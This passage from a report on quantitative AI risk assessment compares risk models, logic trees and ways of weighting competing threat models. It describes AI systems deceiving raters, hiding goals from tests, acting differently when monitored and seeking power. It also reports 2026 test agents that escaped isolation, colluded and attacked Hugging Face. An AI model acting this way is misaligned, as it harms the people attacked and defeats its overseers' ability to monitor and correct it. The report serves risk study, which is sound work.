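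But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly represent a cycle in which attackers improve, defenders respond and attackers change their methods again. An assessor can get round this by drawing a separate copy of each node for every month, but each copy needs its own probabilities. Large networks are already demanding, since a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. The proposal also leaves open whether one large network should cover many limits or each kind of limit should have its own. It is a research plan, and others would still have to build the networks.

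Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her co-authors concentrate on finding hazards. Their *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to consider harms from an AI system's incompetence as well as its competence, and to examine how its different features interact. Assessors then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of assigning precise probabilities, and record the assumptions behind each judgement. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood is

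P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

The broad search should make assessors less likely to miss scenarios, though Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of them. The wide bands also avoid false precision, but each band covers only uncertainty about the scenario it describes. The formula has no obvious place for an accident in which nobody misuses anything, so an assessor would need a different chain to model one.

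### Several risk models and what their agreement shows

Jackson and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants broadly expected the field to need several risk models. A regulator asking whether a risk has crossed a limit may need a different model from a company choosing between safety measures. The report also recommends comparing models that make different assumptions about the same risk, and suggests averaging their results.

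SaferAI's nine risk models describe different attacks that can all happen in the same year, so their losses add up, as in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios. They are not alternative models of the same attack, so averaging them would not express uncertainty about the structure of the ransomware scenario. That would require another model of the ransomware attack, perhaps one in which defenders respond or attackers can bypass one of the steps.

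The workshop also suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the possible harm. Missing scenarios can only add to the total, but the estimated losses in the included scenarios could be too high if safeguards work or defenders adapt, and these overestimates could outweigh what is missing. Before treating a total as a lower bound, an assessor would need to check that none of its parts is an overestimate. Even a valid lower bound cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, because that requires an upper bound.

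According to the report, confidence should increase when risk models built on different assumptions give similar results. It is hard, though, to build models whose assumptions differ. The report also proposes that teams reuse parts of each other's networks and use common lists of attack steps, and names MITRE ATT&CK as a good starting point. This would save work and make results easier to compare. But if the common list omitted a step or a route, every team that relied on it might omit it too.

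Shared tests create a similar problem. If two teams both estimate attackers' abilities from Cybench and the scores are misleading, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The SaferAI team found no suitable test for some skills, including social engineering, and had to extrapolate from the two tests it used. Another team that extrapolated from the same two tests would add little independent evidence about those skills.

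Agreement is still harder to interpret when the "experts" are language models. SaferAI checked its estimator by having it estimate the same kind of uplift once from Cybench results and once from BountyBench results. The estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which the team took as evidence of internal consistency. However, the same language model produced both estimates, so any bias in it could affect them equally. Different language models may also have learned from much of the same text. The workshop report adds that using AI models to estimate the risks from AI models is partly circular, and that the models' answers could become strategic as they grow more capable.

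The report also suggests that agreement on the ranking of safety measures may be enough for a decision, even if the estimated losses differ. But model structures can agree on a ranking because they omit the same thing. At the three-barrier plant, a fourth barrier ranks above separate power supplies under both structures A and C, because neither includes a shared cause of failure.

The ransomware scenario gives some support to the report's other claim, that disagreement is informative. The human experts and the language model agreed fairly well on the probabilities of the steps, and much less on how many attackers there are, how many attempts they make and how much damage they do. The researchers therefore know which estimates need more evidence. But the experts and the model filled in the same network, so comparing their answers could not reveal disagreement about its structure.

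## Representing competing threat models in an AI risk estimate

People who study AI risk disagree about threat models as well as numbers. A threat model is an account of who or what would cause harm, by what steps and for what reason, and two threat models may have no steps in common. An estimate based on only one of them leaves out the chance that another is right.

### What the threat models claim

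Four threat models are common. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, as in SaferAI's ransomware scenarios. In another, AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and seek power to achieve them, as Carlsmith's 2021 report describes. In a third, accidents arise among many systems that nobody controls as a whole. In the fourth, people gradually lose influence to AI without any single disaster.

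Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, observe that most research on large-scale harm from AI concentrates on one misaligned system. They give the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of harm without a single culprit. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. In their fictional "production web", companies automate nearly every job because competitors that automate more slowly fail. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and use up farmland, water and oxygen. By the time people agree that this is harmful, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot easily shut them down.

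*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. An assessor who considered only events that are catastrophic by themselves would discard every step of this pathway.

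### Threats that coexist and explanations that compete

Most of these threats can occur together. Criminals can use AI in the same year that trading programs crash a market, so the two belong under an OR gate, like the power failure and the stray hose at the three-barrier plant.

Classifying harms can make threat models look mutually exclusive and complete when they may be neither. Critch and Russell sort harms into six types by asking whether one group is accountable for the AI, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected harm, whether they intended it, and whether they acted for a state. Every harm falls into exactly one type, but harms of different types can happen in the same world. Having a category for every harm also doesn't mean that every pathway to harm has been found. Critch and Russell note that sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day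 of the month would also be exhaustive, but it would be useless.

Threat models compete when their claims about the same systems are incompatible or when they explain the same behaviour differently. Suppose an AI system deceives the people who rate its answers. It may have learned to do so because pleasing falsehoods earned high ratings, or it may be hiding a goal it expects people to oppose. More accurate ratings might solve the problem in the first case, but in the second they might only teach the system to hide its goal more carefully.

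Broad labels such as "misuse" and "misalignment" work poorly as competing threat models because they overlap. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes the category of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. A risk model that first divided scenarios by whether a human or an AI was responsible would have no clear place for such a group, and might count it twice. The talk also distinguishes between the threats posed by a misaligned system on a single server and one deployed throughout a major military. An assessor will get clearer alternatives by asking about specific facts, such as whether systems keep pursuing a goal after their instructions change.

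### Early maps of the disagreements

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one threat model, in which an AI improves itself until it can take control from humanity. In the tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions, including the failure of containment and of human attempts to give the AI safe goals. Several parts of the tree have an "other" branch for possibilities that nobody has described, and these branches could hold a leak term.

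The tree also represents a dispute about structure. Developers might try to make an AI's goals safe before its launch, while it improves itself, or both. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one successful attempt would be enough, so they joined the two possible failures with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". For example, if each attempt fails independently with probability 0.3, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.09 with an AND gate, which requires both to fail, and 0.51 with an OR gate, which requires only one to fail. With equal weights on the two gates, the mean is 0.30. They suggested assigning probabilities to the gates in this way but gave no numbers, because they considered many of the parameters too uncertain.

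The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped a wider range of disputes. Its 2022 summary report covers the main hypotheses in the debate and how they depend on each other, and describes software that can combine their probabilities. Maps like these have not yet led to agreed estimates. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative, with few systematic ways to assign probabilities to scenarios. Researchers usually express uncertainty about model structure by describing several scenarios.

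### From separate risk models to a logic tree

An assessor could build a separate risk model for each scenario and add up the results, as SaferAI does. This suits threats that coexist, but a threat without a risk model adds nothing to the total. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption, so the accumulative threat model would be missing from the total. The scenarios may also share a source of error, such as tests that miss some of an AI system's abilities. If so, treating the scenarios as independent understates the chance of a very bad total.

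A Bayesian network can include a node for "which structure holds", with an arrow to every node whose probabilities depend on the answer. Evidence about any of these nodes then changes the weights of the structures, which in turn changes the other estimates. However, with three structures, the probability table for each of these nodes becomes three times as large. Some nodes may also have no meaning under some structures, such as "what does the attacker want?" when the harm is an accident.

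A logic tree avoids that difficulty because each path is a complete risk model with its own parts. A false premise ends the calculation in Carlsmith's chain, but in a tree it leads to another path with its own risk.

In an invented example, an assessor wants to estimate the yearly probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Experts disagree about four questions, some of which arise only if an earlier question is answered a particular way.

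| Disputed question | When it arises | Weight on yes | Weight on no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the most capable systems pursue goals of their own? | Always | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Can interactions between systems cause severe accidents? | Systems have no goals of their own | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Can people usually stop such accidents in time? | Interactions can cause them | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Do tests before release reveal the systems' goals? | Systems have goals of their own | 0.5 | 0.5 |

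The answers form five paths. Each path's risk includes all the threats that can coexist on it, so the risk on the second and third paths includes misuse as well as accidents.

| Path | Weight | Yearly risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals of their own, no severe accidents | 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.100% |
| Severe accidents possible, people can usually stop them | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.072% |
| Severe accidents possible, people usually cannot stop them | 0.12 | 1.9% | 0.228% |
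| Goals of their own, tests reveal them | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.040% |
| Goals of their own, tests miss them | 0.10 | 3.6% | 0.360% |
| Mean | 1.00 | | 0.800% |

The last path has a tenth of the weight but contributes 45 per cent of the mean. The mean would fall to 0.48 per cent if researchers proved that tests reveal such goals, and rise to 1.12 per cent if they proved that tests do not.

### Choosing between two safeguards

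The first two questions divide the five paths into three rival structures. Under "misuse only", systems do what users ask, and malicious users cause the harm. Under "misuse and accidents", interactions between systems also cause harm. Under "own goals", systems pursue their own goals regardless of who is using them.

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. Safeguard X screens users. It cuts the risk by 80 per cent under "misuse only" and by 20 per cent under "misuse and accidents", but does nothing under "own goals". Safeguard Y requires the user to approve every risky action. It does nothing under "misuse only", because a malicious user would approve the action. It cuts the risk by 30 per cent under "misuse and accidents" and by 50 per cent under "own goals".

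| Structure | Weight | Risk now | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Misuse and accidents | 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Own goals | 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean | | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.51% |

Safeguard Y leaves less risk on average than X, although it is useless under the structure with the most weight. A developer who considered only that structure would choose X. Y is better whenever "own goals" has a weight above about 0.14, no matter how the assessor divides the remaining weight between the other two structures.

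An adjustment factor would hide Y's advantage, as it hid the benefit of separate power supplies at the three-barrier plant. If "misuse only" were the reference model, a factor with a mean of 4 would give the correct mean risk of 0.8 per cent. But X would appear to reduce that risk to 0.16 per cent, while Y would appear to leave it at 0.8 per cent.

### Evidence that could change the weights

An observation changes the weights only if it is more probable under some structures than others. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong empirical evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in how people specify their tasks. The evidence for misaligned power-seeking was conceptual, with no public examples from real systems. Anyone who gave that threat model a high or low weight in 2023 was therefore relying mainly on arguments. Later incidents have supplied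 more observations, but the same incident can fit several structures.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other and joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them.

One explanation is that the agents did what the test encouraged, since it rewarded successful hacking and failed to confine them. On this view, a malicious user could direct similar agents at a target, which fits "misuse only". Another is that the idea spread from agent to agent, and the group did something few would have done alone. A third is that the agents had goals beyond the test, and information about the scoring was useful for pursuing them. If such an attack was about equally likely under all three structures, it should leave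 their weights nearly unchanged, however serious it was. It could still raise the estimated risk under every structure by showing that the barriers around the agents were weaker than developers had assumed.

Evaluators could learn more by repeating the test in a simulation and changing one condition at a time, much as switching off one barrier at the plant would reveal an overload.

| Change to the test | Agents do what the test encourages | Attack depends on interaction | Agents have goals of their own |
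|---|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone | Attacks continue | Attacks become rare | Attacks continue |
| Make an attack useless for the score | Attacks stop | Attacks stop | Attacks may continue |
| Forbid attacks, with and without visible monitoring | Attacks stop in both cases | Attacks may continue in both cases | Attacks may continue only without monitoring |

Suppose the probability that the agents attack even when an attack cannot improve the score is 0.1 under each of the first two structures and 0.5 under "own goals". If they attack, the weight of "own goals" rises from 0.20 to 0.56 and the mean yearly risk rises from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent. If they do not, the weight falls only to 0.12 and the mean risk to 0.7 per cent.

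Stopping is weak evidence here partly because a system with hidden goals might recognise the simulation and behave well. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants raised the same concern about AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them. The results would also apply most directly to the agents tested, and other systems could behave differently.

Some experiments improve the numbers within a structure but hardly affect the weights given to competing structures. Developers already run "uplift studies", which measure, for example, how much better novice hackers do on a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model. The results help estimate the risk from misuse but provide little evidence about whether AI systems have goals of their own.

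Gradual loss of influence needs a different kind of evidence, because no single incident would reveal it. One possible source is a drill in which a bank or hospital tries to operate for a day without its AI systems. If such drills failed more often each year, that would support the claim that people are losing the ability to stop relying on AI.

### Who would set the weights

In the SSHAC process, which seismologists use for nuclear sites, proponents argue for particular models, and separate evaluators question the proponents, examine the data and weight the models. A peer review panel follows the work from the start and checks that the evaluators have considered the full range of defensible views.

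For AI, proponents would be easy to find, but neutral evaluators would be harder to recruit because many people with the necessary knowledge work for AI developers or have publicly committed themselves to one threat model. Evaluators can have opinions, but they must be able to state the best case for each structure and explain why it received its weight. A panel could include specialists from nuclear safety or seismology who have weighted rival models before and have no stake in the AI debate, though they would need time to learn the subject.

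Some participants at the workshop proposed a similar division of labour, in which developers would produce the baseline risk models and outside evaluators would challenge them with independent information. Jackson and colleagues report that the same organisation should not help a developer and later audit it. Their report also suggests legal protection for developers that disclose a risk before they have a remedy. Otherwise, developers may have good reason to withhold the evidence that evaluators most need. Some of that evidence could help attackers, so participants favoured giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public. They thought that a risk model's structure would often be more useful to share than its parameter values, and that the values can be more sensitive.

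A permanent body could combine the work of several teams, as the IPCC does for climate science. But governments have pressured the IPCC, and AI developers have strong commercial reasons to want low estimates. Broad membership could make the results more legitimate but would also give interested parties more ways to influence them.

Revisions to an AI risk model would have to come quickly. The USGS can use one national earthquake model for years because faults change slowly. Workshop participants generally thought that AI risk models should be updated when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. To notice that an assumption has failed, somebody has to keep a record of each assumption and the evidence for it. At the plant in the earlier examples, that record would have included whether anyone had carried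 out the refit.

### Objections to weighting threat models

Kasirzadeh doubts that numbers can capture threats this varied, especially when data on unprecedented events are scarce and unreliable. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the result depends mostly on the weights people start with, as it did for the plant after ten demands without a release. Experiments with agents can help, but someone still has to judge how probable each experimental result is under each structure, and experts may disagree about that too.

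The correct structure could also change. The power supplies at the three-barrier plant stay the same until somebody changes them, so evidence about them stays relevant. Developers replace AI systems within months, and a new training method could produce systems with goals of their own even if earlier systems had none. Pooling evidence from old and new systems could then make an assessor more confident in a structure that no longer applies. The assessor could give old evidence less weight, but would then have even less data to work with.

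A panel using SSHAC-style procedures can require written reasons and publish them, but it cannot make experts' judgements independent of their interests. An evaluator whose employer sells AI systems may favour a structure that implies low risk, and one whose funding depends on concern about AI takeover may favour the "own goals" structure.

A weight of 0.2 on "own goals" can also look as well founded as the plant's weight of 0.25 on a shared power supply, even though an inspector could find out in an afternoon whether the plant's supply is shared. Suppose one expert gives "own goals" 0.02 and another gives it 0.5, and both divide the rest between the other structures in the same proportions as before. Their mean risks are 0.53 and 1.25 per cent, a factor of only about 2.4 apart, but the first expert should choose safeguard X and the second Y, a disagreement that averaging their weights would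 hide.
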